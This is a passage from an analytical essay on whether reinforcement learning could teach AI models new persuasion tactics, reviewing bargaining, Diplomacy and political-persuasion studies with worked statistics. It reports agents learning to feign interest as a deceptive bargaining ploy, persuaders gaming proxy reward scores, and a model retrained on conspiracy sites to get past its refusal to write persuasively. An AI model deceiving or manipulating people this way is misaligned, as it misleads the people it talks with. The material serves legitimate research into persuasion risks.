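### What would count as going beyond the human record

All these tests compare a trained model with its pretrained version, not with what humans can do. A model that learns to solve a standard competition problem has gained an ability, but thousands of students already had it.

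Mathematics allows a more direct test. When a model proves a theorem that nobody had proved before, the proof is outside the human record, regardless of the model's pass@k curve. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so nobody has to take the developer's word for it. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the developer claims, and that the result wasn't already published in an old, overlooked paper.

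Such a proof would still not show that reinforcement learning was responsible. The model may have succeeded because it had read more mathematics than any person, made thousands of attempts, or had help from a mathematician who chose the problem and suggested an approach. To credit reinforcement learning, researchers would have to give the pretrained model the same problem, tools and number of attempts, and see it fail.

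A new mathematical result doesn't have to use a new kind of reasoning, since most good mathematics applies known techniques in an unexpected order. So although mathematics is the strongest evidence that a model can go beyond what people have written, it is, like Go, better evidence for new combinations than for wholly new tactics.

### How rare a tactic can be

Reinforcement learning could lead to new persuasive tactics even if it only sharpens abilities a model already has, because a pretrained model can produce remarks that no human persuader has made. Suppose the car-free chatbot asks about front doors in one conversation out of 10,000 before reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning makes it ask every time, it has only sharpened an existing behavior, but residents would still encounter a tactic that no campaigner had used.

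Persuasion also has one advantage over mathematics here, because the chatbot earns partial credit when a resident moves from 40 to 42 on the scale. It would therefore rarely face a group of identical failures. But, like a campaigner testing a tactic, it needs many trials to tell a small effect from chance. If the door question adds 4 points and ratings vary as much as in the earlier examples, the chatbot would have to ask it roughly 300 times to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, even with unlimited other conversations for comparison.

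If the chatbot asks the question once in 10,000 conversations, that means 3 million conversations, which would take a month for the company in our earlier example, with its 100,000 a day. At once in a million, it would take about eight years. The model might learn to ask the question sooner, because training adjusts it long before anyone could be sure of the effect, and every lucky adjustment makes the next use more likely. But it might also drop the question after a few unlucky conversations. A large company could therefore find moderately rare tactics this way, but for extremely rare ones it would need some way of making the chatbot try them more often.

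### Learning to bargain with a copy

A mathematics problem has the same correct answer whatever the model writes, but the outcome of a conversation also depends on the other person. An early experiment shows what can go wrong when a model practises on a simulated person.

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) studied bargaining over a few books, hats and balls. Each side knew only what the items were worth to itself, could score up to 10 points, and got nothing if the two failed to agree. Bargaining is mostly trade, but each side also tries to change what the other believes about its wishes. The researchers trained a small language model to imitate 5,808 human negotiations, then used reinforcement learning to raise its score.

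Training both bargainers at once made them drift away from human language, because the score didn't reward English and two copies can communicate in any code they develop. So the researchers trained only one side, kept its partner fixed as an imitation of people, and returned to imitation training after every four rounds of reinforcement learning.

They also tested planning ahead. The model drafted ten replies, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sent the reply with the best average result.

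| Agent | Score against the imitation model | Score against people | Talks with people that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score against its practice partner, an imitation model, by 1.7 points but lowered its score against people by 0.4. The agent had learned to bargain hard, often by repeating the same demand in different words. The imitation model tended to give in, but people often walked away, even though this left them with nothing.

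Some agents also learned to feign interest. In one conversation, an agent asked for books that were worth nothing to it, then gave them up as a concession and got everything of value to it. The people in the training data had mostly been honest, and nobody had told the model to deceive. Training on results produced a tactic that imitation alone was unlikely to produce, though people already use it when they haggle.

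In training, the agents also picked up a tactic that looks less like anything people do. They sometimes opened a message with "I agree" and then made a different offer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that in the human conversations this phrase usually came just before the end, so the models had learned that it makes acceptance more likely. The tactic may have worked on the practice partner, but human partners found it frustrating.

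### Diplomacy and the human penalty

The board game Diplomacy raises the same problem on a larger scale. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and usually need allies to win. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk, so they signal their intentions through their moves.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains why self-play, which worked well in Go, fails in Diplomacy even with infinite computing power. Players who need to cooperate must share conventions, such as what counts as a friendly move. Many sets of conventions would work equally well, and self-play may settle on one that no human uses. An earlier agent, DORA, learned without human games and was superhuman in a two-player version, where there is nobody to cooperate with. In the full game, it did well with copies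 of itself but badly with other agents. Starting self-play from human play didn't solve the problem, because the agent still drifted away from the way humans play.

The solution was to charge the agent for departing from human play. The researchers first trained a model to imitate people. During planning and training, each player then maximized

expected reward − λ × D(π ‖ τ),

where π gives the probabilities of the player's own moves and τ gives those of the imitation model. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π departs from τ:

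D(π ‖ τ) = the sum over all moves a of π(a) × log[π(a) / τ(a)].

It is zero when the two are identical, and it grows quickly when the player favours moves that humans hardly ever make. The number λ sets how heavily this difference counts against the reward. With λ at zero, only the reward counts, and with a very large λ, the player imitates people.

If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best policy under this penalty makes the probability of each move proportional to

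τ(a) × exp(reward of a / λ).

Suppose our chatbot can either argue for clean air, which gains 5 points, or ask about the front door, which gains 9. The imitation model asks about the door once in 10,000 times. The chatbot would ask about it 0.03% of the time with λ = 4, about 0.5% with λ = 1, and about 99.9% with λ = 0.25. A heavy penalty can therefore suppress a good new tactic as well as nonsense.

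Developers often use a similar penalty to keep a language model close to its pretrained version. When Yue and colleagues added a small one, pass@1 stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower than without the penalty.

Bakhtin and colleagues partly avoided this drawback by using different values of λ for different purposes. Their agent, Diplodocus, modeled the other players as staying fairly close to human habits, but used a low λ to choose its own moves. They entered two versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, ranging from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people. The two versions had the highest average scores among participants who played more than two games.

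Cicero, an agent for the full game with conversation, also stayed close to human play. Shi (2025), who helped build it, describes in *Persuasion for Social Good* a planning engine trained by reinforcement learning and a separate language model that turned its plans into messages. Cicero negotiated successfully with people and came second in an online tournament, but reinforcement learning was unlikely to produce new ways of putting things, because a different model wrote the sentences.

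Diplodocus suggests a way to train a persuader that can still find new tactics. The simulated listener has to react like a person, but the persuader can depart more freely from human habits. However, a listener trained to imitate people has learned only from how they respond to things that people say. The further a remark is from anything in the human record, the less reliably the listener's reaction predicts a real person's. Training against a simulated listener can therefore produce tactics that nobody has used, but the developer has to try them on people to find out whether they work.

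## Where a training signal for persuasion could come from

A search can find better tactics only if its score distinguishes them from worse ones. AlphaGo's training could separate good moves from bad ones because every game ended in a win or a loss, but a conversation about a car-free centre has no such result. The developer has to get a score from residents, from a model that imitates them, or from the records of a product that people already use. How far training could go beyond human tactics depends largely on how good these scores are.

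### What it costs to ask people

Imagine two versions of the chatbot that differ in one tactic. To find out which is more persuasive, the developer has to try each version on about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

residents, where σ is the standard deviation of their ratings and δ is the true difference between the tactics in points. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The earlier examples used a standard deviation of 25, but the developer can reduce it by taking each resident's starting attitude into account. If ratings before and after the conversation have a correlation of 0.6, it falls to 20. Detecting a difference of one point then takes

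n = 2 × 7.84 × 400 / 1 ≈ 6,300 residents per version.

If each conversation lasted 14 minutes, the two groups would spend about 2,900 hours talking. Hackenburg and colleagues paid the ordinary panel members who acted as persuaders £12 an hour. At that rate, the comparison would cost £35,000, and 4.9 million conversations, one for each of AlphaGo Zero's games, would cost about £14 million and allow roughly 390 such comparisons. A large AI company could afford that, but it would have to find people for more than 250 times as many conversations as Hackenburg and colleagues collected.

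Training doesn't require certainty about every tactic, however. With only 100 residents per version, the better tactic will have the higher average about 64% of the time. That is too unreliable to support a published finding, but a training process that makes thousands of such choices will still move toward better tactics.

Large effects are also much cheaper to find than small ones. A tactic worth ten points could be detected with about 63 residents per version, so once the chatbot had tried a very powerful tactic, the cost of participants would not delay its discovery for long. The cost mainly makes it harder to gradually refine many small effects, which is where machines should have their advantage according to the 2020 argument about complicated engines.

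### Scores that arrive late or go out of date

A resident gives a rating straight after the conversation, but the campaigner cares about the vote, which may be months away. If the difference between two tactics faded as much as the AI's effect did in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, a one-point difference would shrink to 0.15 points, and detecting it would take about 46 times as many people, or 290,000 per version. The developer would also have to wait most of a year before each adjustment. Training on the immediate rating avoids the wait, but it favours tactics that work for a quarter of an hour, whether or not their effect lasts longer.

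The listeners may also change, whereas the rules of Go stayed fixed for AlphaGo. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a role-playing exercise about how language models are trained lowered the odds that an AI would persuade participants by 42%. If the AI would otherwise have persuaded half of them, it would persuade about 37% after the exercise. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

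### Choosing with an imperfect scorer

The developer can save money by training a reward model on a few thousand real conversations and using it to choose among new messages. If the messages' true effects follow a bell curve, the best of 100 will on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. But if the reward model's scores have a correlation of r with the true effects, the message with the highest score will on average be only r × 2.5 standard deviations above it, or 0.75 if r = 0.3.

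With the standard deviation of 3.42 points from the study of model size, selection would produce these average gains over a typical message:

| Messages to choose from | Perfect scorer | Scorer with r = 0.3 | Same scorer with a rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 8.6 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 11.1 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 13.2 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

The weak scorer needs about four million messages to do as well as a perfect one choosing among ten.

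The last column shows how harder selection can backfire. It assumes that one message in 1,000 contains a flaw that makes the reward model score it above everything else, although real residents find the message only average. The flaw rarely appears among ten messages but almost certainly appears among 10,000. The reward model then almost always picks a flawed message, and the gain disappears even as the score reaches its highest level. Reinforcement learning can make this worse than simple selection does, because once the model happens to produce a flawed message, training makes it more likely to produce others.

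A correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, but we can work out what it is worth. If the developer tests each message on k people, the correlation between the average result and the true effect is

r = s / √(s² + σ²/k),

where s is the standard deviation of the true effects. With s = 3.42 and σ = 20, three or four people per message are enough for a correlation of 0.3, and about 146 for 0.9. A reward model this weak is therefore no better than asking a handful of residents, though it can do so millions of times for almost nothing. Testing 100 messages on 146 people each would take 14,600 readers and gain about 7.7 points, far more than the weak reward model could achieve with 10,000 messages. A sensible developer would combine the two, using the reward model to discard bad messages and people to check the winners. Adding those results to the training data would also correct some of the reward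 model's mistakes.

### Practising on simulated persuadees

A model can also simulate a listener's responses, rather than only predict a score. *Designing an Automatic Agent for Repeated Language based Persuasion Games* (Raifer, Rotman and colleagues, 2021) combined a simulated listener with the kind of search that AlphaGo used. In each of the game's ten rounds, a travel agent sees seven scored reviews of a hotel and shows one of them, without its score, to a customer, who accepts or rejects the hotel. The agent earns a point for each acceptance. A customer who accepts receives a randomly chosen score from the seven, minus 8, and so tends to lose points on a bad hotel. An agent who always shows the most flattering review may therefore lose the customer's trust.

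The researchers considered large-scale tests on people too expensive, so they trained a model of the customer on 408 games between people. It correctly predicted 82.4% of customers' decisions in new games. For comparison, always predicting that the customer would accept would have been right 72% of the time in the training games. Their agent used this model to simulate the rest of the game before choosing a review.

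Across six simulated customers, the agent sold an average of 7.02 hotels per game, compared with 6.89 for a rule that always showed the review with the highest score. The agent beat the rule by 7.12 to 6.77 against the customer model it used for planning, but lost by 7.04 to 7.82 against a second model that predicted real customers almost as well. Practising on only one of these models could therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about the other. The agent also could not invent a new kind of message, because people had written all the reviews.

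Language models now make it possible to practise persuasion in open conversation. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) bases its training on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory about what information a persuader should reveal to a rational listener. For example, a resident thinks there is a 30% chance that a car-free centre would help local shops, and will support the plan if that chance reaches 50%. A campaigner commissions a study under a rule that the resident knows. The study will report good news whenever the plan would help, and also in three sevenths of the cases in which it wouldn't. It therefore reports good news 60% of the time and is right in half of those cases, so good news raises the resident's belief to 50% and the campaigner gains their support. A study that always reported the truth would gain it only 30% of the time.

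No other rule does better than 60%. A rational listener's possible beliefs after the message must average out to the original belief, so anything that raises them in some cases has to lower them in others. This sets an exact limit on how well the campaigner can do with a rational listener. A new tactic could beat that limit only by exploiting some way in which real people depart from the theory.

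Cheng and You used reinforcement learning to train a small model with 3 billion parameters against one simulated listener, Llama-3.1-8B. The two discussed claims from online debates, and the reward was how far the listener moved on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. The researchers then tried the trained persuader on two other listeners. These are the average gains over three rounds of conversation, with the first of the two training algorithms they tried:

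| Simulated listener | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the training partner | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Some of the improvement carried over, so the persuader had learned more than the quirks of one listener. But replacing the Llama listener with Mistral changed the results much more than training did, and nobody knows which of these listeners, if any, resembles a real resident. The trained model also remained far behind the best models of the time. Against the same Llama listener, DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.27 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 1.04, without further training by Cheng and You. For both large and small models, the most common tactics were citing evidence, establishing credibility and describing the impact of a choice, all of which people have used for centuries. Nobody tried to persuade the 45 people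 in the study, who only judged whether the listener's reactions in transcripts looked reasonable.

### Reading the listener's mind

Developers can look inside a simulated persuadee, which they can't do with a real one. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) used this advantage in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* to address the common training problem that a single result at the end of a conversation doesn't show which of the persuader's remarks helped.

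In the PersuArena environment, a language model plays a listener with a hidden personality and rules for reacting to persuasion. One listener may resist because the proposal threatens their identity, while another dislikes pressure of any kind. If the persuader repeats a strategy more than twice without progress, the listener becomes permanently immune to it. The conversation can end in acceptance, conditional acceptance, rejection or no decision.

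After each reply, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the copy three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the listener was becoming more open to the proposal. They then deleted the copy, so the questions couldn't affect the real conversation. For each question, they subtracted the model's probability of answering "no" from its probability of answering "yes". If B is the average of these three differences, the reward for turn t is

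(B after turn t − B after turn t − 1) / 2.

A remark that raises B from −0.4 to 0.2 therefore receives a reward of 0.3. The persuader also received a reward for the final decision and for the quality of its strategy, as judged by another model.

With this training, a model with 4 billion parameters won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios. The best model without such training, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 25.8%, and the same small model trained without the belief questions reached 35.8%. The trained persuader also did better than the untrained ones against two listeners not used in its training, though its acceptance rate ranged from 45% to 75%.

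The persuader usually began by asking about the listener's concerns, then presented a detailed plan and asked for a commitment. Nobody had told it to do this, but any good salesperson would recognize the method. PersuArena was likely to reward it because the simulated listeners had hidden concerns and penalized repetition. A persuader can learn the rules researchers build into a simulated listener, but those rules contain only the psychology researchers already know or assume.

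PersuArena also provides an example of harder optimization going wrong. When the researchers doubled the weight on the belief questions, the persuader moved the listener's measured beliefs just as far, but full acceptance fell to 30%. It had become good at making listeners feel receptive but worse at getting them to accept. This happened even though the score came from inside the same model that made the decision. A developer who used that score as a substitute for real people's decisions would also have to deal with the gap between the model and real people. Liu, Shen and colleagues say that PersuArena is for controlled experiments and do not claim that it simulates people accurately.

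### How closely simulators match people

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) reports that most earlier studies asked models to judge arguments rather than testing whether a model in the listener's position would change its mind as a person does. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared models with people directly in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in Britain for their views on three topics, including a universal basic income, then showed them three Reddit comments on each and asked again. Six language models each simulated every participant, using that person's starting views, demographic details and personality traits.

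On average, five of the six models ended up with views close to the participants'. But the models' views shifted more often than people's did, and by less each time. The researchers also asked people and models to rank the comments by how convincing they were. Each model's average correlation with people's rankings was almost zero, between −0.04 and 0.02, where 1 would mean identical rankings and −1 opposite ones.

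This is a problem for training, which depends on identifying which message works better. A simulator can predict the average change correctly and still be useless for choosing between messages. But the result doesn't show that a reward model's correlation would also be zero. People disagreed widely about which comments were convincing, so nobody could have predicted individual rankings well. A developer only needs to predict which message works best on average, and can train the reward model on real results, which these six models didn't have.

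An inaccurate simulator can also make an ineffective tactic look effective. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked human participants to rate their belief before and after a conversation with an AI persuader, and after each of its messages. About half of the participants barely changed their belief. The others shifted a lot early on and then drifted partway back.

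The researchers then built a simulated listener that keeps track of connected beliefs. A resident's belief that a car-free centre is a good idea might depend on beliefs about air quality, shops and parking. A language model divides each message into claims, a set of equations adjusts the relevant beliefs, and the model writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs. For comparison, the researchers used two listeners without the equations, an ordinary language model and one with the same map of connected beliefs in its instructions.

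All three listeners talked with six persuaders. Five were advanced language models, and the sixth just repeated on every turn that the claim was true, or that it was false. The sixth ranked second with the ordinary listener, first with the listener that had the map in its instructions, and last with the listener that used equations. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5's arguments moved the ordinary listener by less than a point out of 100, while repetition moved it by 89.

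A chatbot that practised on the ordinary listener might therefore learn to stop giving reasons. That result would apply only to the simulator, but it would seem remarkable to someone looking for tactics beyond human text. Moore and colleagues call this sensitivity a warning sign for anyone training against simulated listeners. They didn't test the repetitive persuader on people, so the expectation that it would fail with them rests mostly on common sense. Their evidence that the new listener resembles people is also limited. A language model judged it about as human-like as real participants, but its final beliefs were barely closer to those of particular people than the other two listeners' were.

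Training against a perfectly rational listener can go wrong in the opposite way. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) tested persuaders on a rational bot before trying them on people, and points out that people might respond to appeals to emotion or authority that don't require an accurate picture of their minds. A persuader trained only on the bot would not be rewarded for using these appeals.

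One remedy is to build known human errors into the listeners. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, did this with equations from psychology and economics. One of them describes how a person combines an existing belief with new evidence:

new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β.

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely that evidence would be if the claim were true than if the claim were false. When α and β both equal 1, this is the rational rule. Say a resident gives the car-free centre a 20% chance of helping shops (odds of 1 to 4), then sees evidence with a strength of 6. A rational resident moves to 60%. A resident who underreacts to evidence, with β = 0.5, moves only to 38%. One who half ignores their old belief, with α = 0.5, moves to 75%.

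The researchers trained small models to follow such rules in cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, whose published trial records run from 1674 to 1913. Training reduced the models' errors by 26.5% for listeners whose parameter values were more extreme than those used in training. In a separate test without training, stronger models given equations fitted to each court session's verdicts matched the real verdicts roughly 5% to 9% better than models given a description of a person.

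Persuaders that practised on a mixture of these listeners changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than persuaders that had practised only on rational ones. The improvement held when the listener was GPT-5-mini. Variety probably helps because a trick that exploits one listener's flaw will often fail on the next. The persuaders learned to stress causes, anticipate counterarguments and handle weak evidence carefully, which are again familiar skills. As in PersuArena, equations for known errors can't reward a persuader for finding an unknown one. A simulated listener trained on many real reactions might contain errors that nobody has noticed, but someone would first have to collect those reactions.

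### Records from products

Companies that run chatbots already have a supply of conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. A company with 100,000 suitable conversations a day would have enough for our one-point comparison in about three hours, without paying participants. It could give users different versions at random, to avoid mistaking a difference between users for a difference between tactics. It could also see what the same users did months later.

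But these records usually don't show what a user now believes about car-free centres. They mainly show what the user did, such as keep talking, press a thumbs-up button, come back the next day or buy something. The company could ask users what they believe, but few would answer, and guessing from their later remarks would introduce new errors.

Sales are different because the seller wants a purchase and already records every one. Suppose 2% of conversations end in a purchase and a new tactic raises this to 2.1%. Detecting the difference takes about 315,000 conversations for each version of the chatbot, which this company would have in under a week. A shop's chatbot could therefore refine its methods in a way that no political campaign has been able to. A purchase that the customer regrets a month later would still count as a success, unless the company also counts refunds.

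Training on product records could also produce the accidental persuasion Altman described. If people who adopt a certain opinion from a chatbot consistently use the chatbot more often, training that rewards return visits could favour conversations that spread the opinion, even if the company neither chose the opinion nor noticed it. Training would have to detect this link among everything else that brings people back.

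Conversations with measured changes of attitude are much rarer than ordinary product records and more useful for training a persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues showed debaters the measured changes from their own conversations, but the debaters did not improve significantly. However, each debater had only about 18 conversations to learn from. If a debater had used a tactic in nine of them and left it out of the other nine, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 18 points. No human could learn much about small effects from so few conversations, but a reward model could learn from all the debaters' conversations at once. Anyone who publishes such transcripts with their results is also publishing training data for persuasion. Moore and colleagues warn that the detailed measurements they recommend for studying persuasion could also help someone build more effective manipulation.

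### Whether persuasion or mathematics comes first

If progress depends on reinforcement learning with a reliable score, machines should surpass people in mathematics before they do in persuasion. A computer can check a formal proof quickly and as often as the developer likes, and the proof stays correct however many people have seen it. Good training signals for persuasion are scarce. Altman expects superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence, but this shortage is a reason to expect a different order for at least some abilities.

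This doesn't refute Altman, who compared persuasion with general intelligence, not with mathematics. General intelligence includes many other abilities that a computer can't easily score, such as running a company. It presumably also includes persuasion, in which case superhuman persuasion can't come later than superhuman general intelligence, and the only dispute is whether it comes well before.

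It also depends on what kind of superhuman persuasion he meant. AI has already beaten champion debaters in conversation, apparently because it could supply so much information so quickly. The researchers hadn't trained it on changes in people's attitudes, so this ability didn't require a reward signal for persuasion. Skills that models learn from problems whose answers can be checked automatically may help too. DeepSeek-R1, the most successful persuader in Cheng and You's tests, had learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning on such problems. But it was also much larger than most of the models it beat, and it was persuading another model rather than a person.

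Finding new persuasive tactics takes search, which requires a way to score each attempt. The shortage of good scores is therefore most damaging to the strongest version of Altman's prediction. It matters least in online sales, where each purchase is a quick and accurate measure of success. If optimization discovers a tactic that no human has used, it is more likely to do so while selling things than while changing people's political views.

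## What happened when models were trained to influence people

The most direct test of persuasion training so far used political conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments run between December 2024 and May 2025 with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers measured changes in participants' attitudes. They both prompted models and trained them to persuade, whereas the later experiments with debaters and canvassers used only prompting.

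### Training a political persuader

One method was supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate chosen examples. The researchers selected about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations from their first experiment and used them to train two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B, which is fifty times larger.

The other method was best-of-n selection with a reward model. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a participant's view would shift, given the conversation so far. In new conversations, they used this reward model to choose among at least 12 drafts of each reply. They randomly assigned participants to a Llama model with neither method, one of them or both.

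The researchers also varied the instructions they gave the models and compared two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained differently:

| Change | Models | Gain in persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | Llama 8B and 405B | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Reward-model selection | Llama 8B and 405B | 2.32 |
| Reward-model selection | Commercial models | 0.63 |
| Prompt to use facts, instead of a basic prompt | All | 2.29 |
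| March 2025 version instead of August 2024 version | GPT-4o | 3.50 |

Supervised training may have failed because a conversation's success often depends on how easy the listener is to persuade. Suppose the quality of conversations has a standard deviation of 3.42 points, as the quality of messages did in the study of model size, and individual reactions vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. The most successful sixth of conversations would then be only about 0.9 points better in quality than the average, and a model that imitated them perfectly would improve by only that much. A reward model can do better because it also learns from the conversations that failed.

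According to the study's abstract, training raised persuasiveness by "as much as 51%", a widely repeated figure. This is a relative gain and appears to come from Llama-3.1-8B, whose effect rose by about 3 percentage points, from about 6 to about 9, with the reward model. The commercial models gained much less, perhaps partly because their drafts were too similar for the reward model's selection to make much difference. In the third experiment, they already moved people by roughly 9 to 12 points without the reward model, so a gain of 0.63 points is a relative increase of well under a tenth.

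In the experiment behind University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), fine-tuning a small model itself added almost nothing to its persuasiveness. The model matched the August version of GPT-4o only when a reward model built from GPT-4o chose its replies. Hackenburg says in the article that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems", but the experiment doesn't show that a small model can match GPT-4o on its own.

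The researchers also used training to test whether tailoring messages to each participant made them more persuasive. About half of the reward model's training conversations came with details such as the participant's age, political views and reasons for their opinion. Across this and two other methods of tailoring, personal information added an average of 0.43 points, and never more than one point. This agrees with the earlier experiments on tailored messages.

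### What the reward model selected

If the reward model had found a new tactic, the number of facts shouldn't fully explain its gain. In fact, it explains only a small part. With selection, the Llama models made 1.15 more checkable claims per conversation. Across the different prompts, each extra claim went with a gain of about 0.30 points, so the additional claims would account for

1.15 × 0.30 ≈ 0.35 points

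out of 2.32. This is a rough estimate, because the first few facts in a conversation may be worth more than later ones. But even if each claim were worth three times as much, the extra claims would explain less than half of the gain.

The remainder could include a new tactic, but a simpler explanation is that selection removed bad replies. The Llama models had only basic training for conversation, so some of their drafts probably missed the point or repeated earlier arguments. In the study of model size, basic competence accounted for most of the difference between small and large models. Removing bad replies would also explain why selection helped the commercial models less, since their developers had already trained them heavily. This explanation is a conjecture that the effect sizes alone cannot confirm.

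Selection was very unlikely to find a very rare tactic, because it only chose among replies that the persuader had already written. If our car-free chatbot asks about front doors in one conversation out of 10,000, drafting 12 replies at each turn would put the question among the drafts in about one conversation out of 800. Reinforcement learning would make the chatbot ask it more often after each success. The researchers also consider their gains a likely lower bound because the reward model only compared replies written under the same instructions, so it could not choose a list of facts over a story.

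Prompting a model to use facts and evidence worked about as well as the reward model did on the Llama models. The average effect was 8.34 points with a basic prompt to "be as persuasive as you can" and 10.60 with the prompt to use facts and evidence. The next best prompt beat the basic one by 1.37 points. Some methods developed for human campaigners did worse than the basic prompt, including moral reframing, which connects a policy to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's views.

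The benefit of facts also depends on the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested chatbots that argued for immigration or against the minimum wage. Instructions to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made GPT less persuasive. A developer who trained GPT to persuade might therefore find a better strategy than reciting facts, though that strategy could easily be another familiar one.

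### What happened to accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims with a model that could search the web, and it rated 81% of them as more accurate than not. Its ratings of a sample of messages agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Selecting messages with the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Supervised training raised it by 4.89 points without making the models significantly more persuasive.

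The prompt to use facts reduced accuracy much more in the most persuasive models. For the March version of GPT-4o, the share of claims that were accurate fell from 78% with other prompts to 62% with this one. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

The evidence suggests that the models had not learned to persuade by lying. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims than with the ordinary prompt to use facts, but its effect was 0.73 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across the experiments, the researchers found no sign that inaccurate claims added persuasive power once they accounted for the total number of claims. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, an account by the British government institute that helped run the study, suggests that models may run out of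 reliable facts as they add more claims. A model rewarded for persuading people could therefore become less truthful even if false statements never raised its score.

The researchers also estimated the combined effect of these methods. They used a statistical model to predict which combinations of model, prompt, training and tailoring would be most persuasive, then examined the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. These moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition, and moved people who had initially disagreed by 26.5. They contained an average of 22.1 claims, four times the usual number, and 29.7% of these were inaccurate. Effects this large rule out a very low limit on how far people can be persuaded, at least for opinions measured straight after a conversation. But they came with a large increase in claims, which people have always used in argument.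 The researchers measured persistence only for GPT-4o without persuasion training, and about two fifths of its effect remained after a month.

### Training on better and worse arguments

A smaller experiment found nearly the opposite result for supervised training. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, 835 people in the United States each read texts on ten issues, such as whether Puerto Rico should become a state. The researchers started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B already altered to refuse fewer requests. Since it still refused to write persuasively, they first trained it on conspiracy websites. They then used supervised training on arguments from Anthropic's published persuasion dataset, followed by preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two outputs.

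The pairs came from the same dataset. Each contained two arguments for the same claim, and the winner was the one whose reader had moved further. Let w be the winning argument, l the losing one, π the model in training and π₀ the model before this stage. The training looks at how much the winner has gained on the loser:

h = log[π(w) / π₀(w)] − log[π(l) / π₀(l)].

The method then minimizes [h − 1/(2τ)]², where τ controls how far the model may change. With τ = 0.5, the target for h is 1, which means the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's has grown to about 2.7 times its starting value. If h goes above 1, training pushes it back down.

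Different groups read texts from the model after each stage, texts from GPT-4, or neutral texts:

| Source of the texts | Average change in attitude |
|---|---|
| Neutral texts | 0.056 |
| Model trained on conspiracy websites | 0.103 |
| The same model after supervised persuasion training | 0.178 |
| The same model after preference optimization as well | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Cohen's d, the usual measure for comparing such figures, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation between people. Supervised persuasion training had an effect of d = 0.30 compared with conspiracy training alone, and preference optimization added d = 0.03. With about 175 people in each group, the 95% interval for the second figure runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.24. The added effect is therefore indistinguishable from zero, but the experiment could have missed an effect nearly as large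 as that of supervised training.

It also had little to learn from. The dataset was small, and the model had already trained on its arguments in the previous stage. If each pair compares one reader's reaction to each argument, one argument may also win only because its reader was easier to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model learned from 56,283 conversations, so it had a much better chance of distinguishing persuasive replies from those that happened to go to easily persuaded people.

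The gain from supervised training may come partly from the model's starting point. A model that has just learned to imitate conspiracy websites might improve by relearning how to write an ordinary argument. The Llama models in the larger study could already hold normal conversations, so they would have less to gain from examples. Another reason for caution is that GPT-4, despite a persuasive prompt and personal information about the reader, did no better than the neutral texts on average. But when the researchers allowed the effect to depend on people's starting attitudes, GPT-4 did better than the neutral texts at every attitude level they examined. They had not preregistered the study.

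A model that writes a single text also can't use tactics that depend on the listener's replies. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, conversations moved people 41% to 52% more than 200-word messages did. Neither kind of training in the smaller study involved trial and error, because the model learned only from existing arguments. The lack of a gain from preference optimization is therefore very weak evidence about whether a model would discover anything through reinforcement learning.

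### Advertisements scored on clicks

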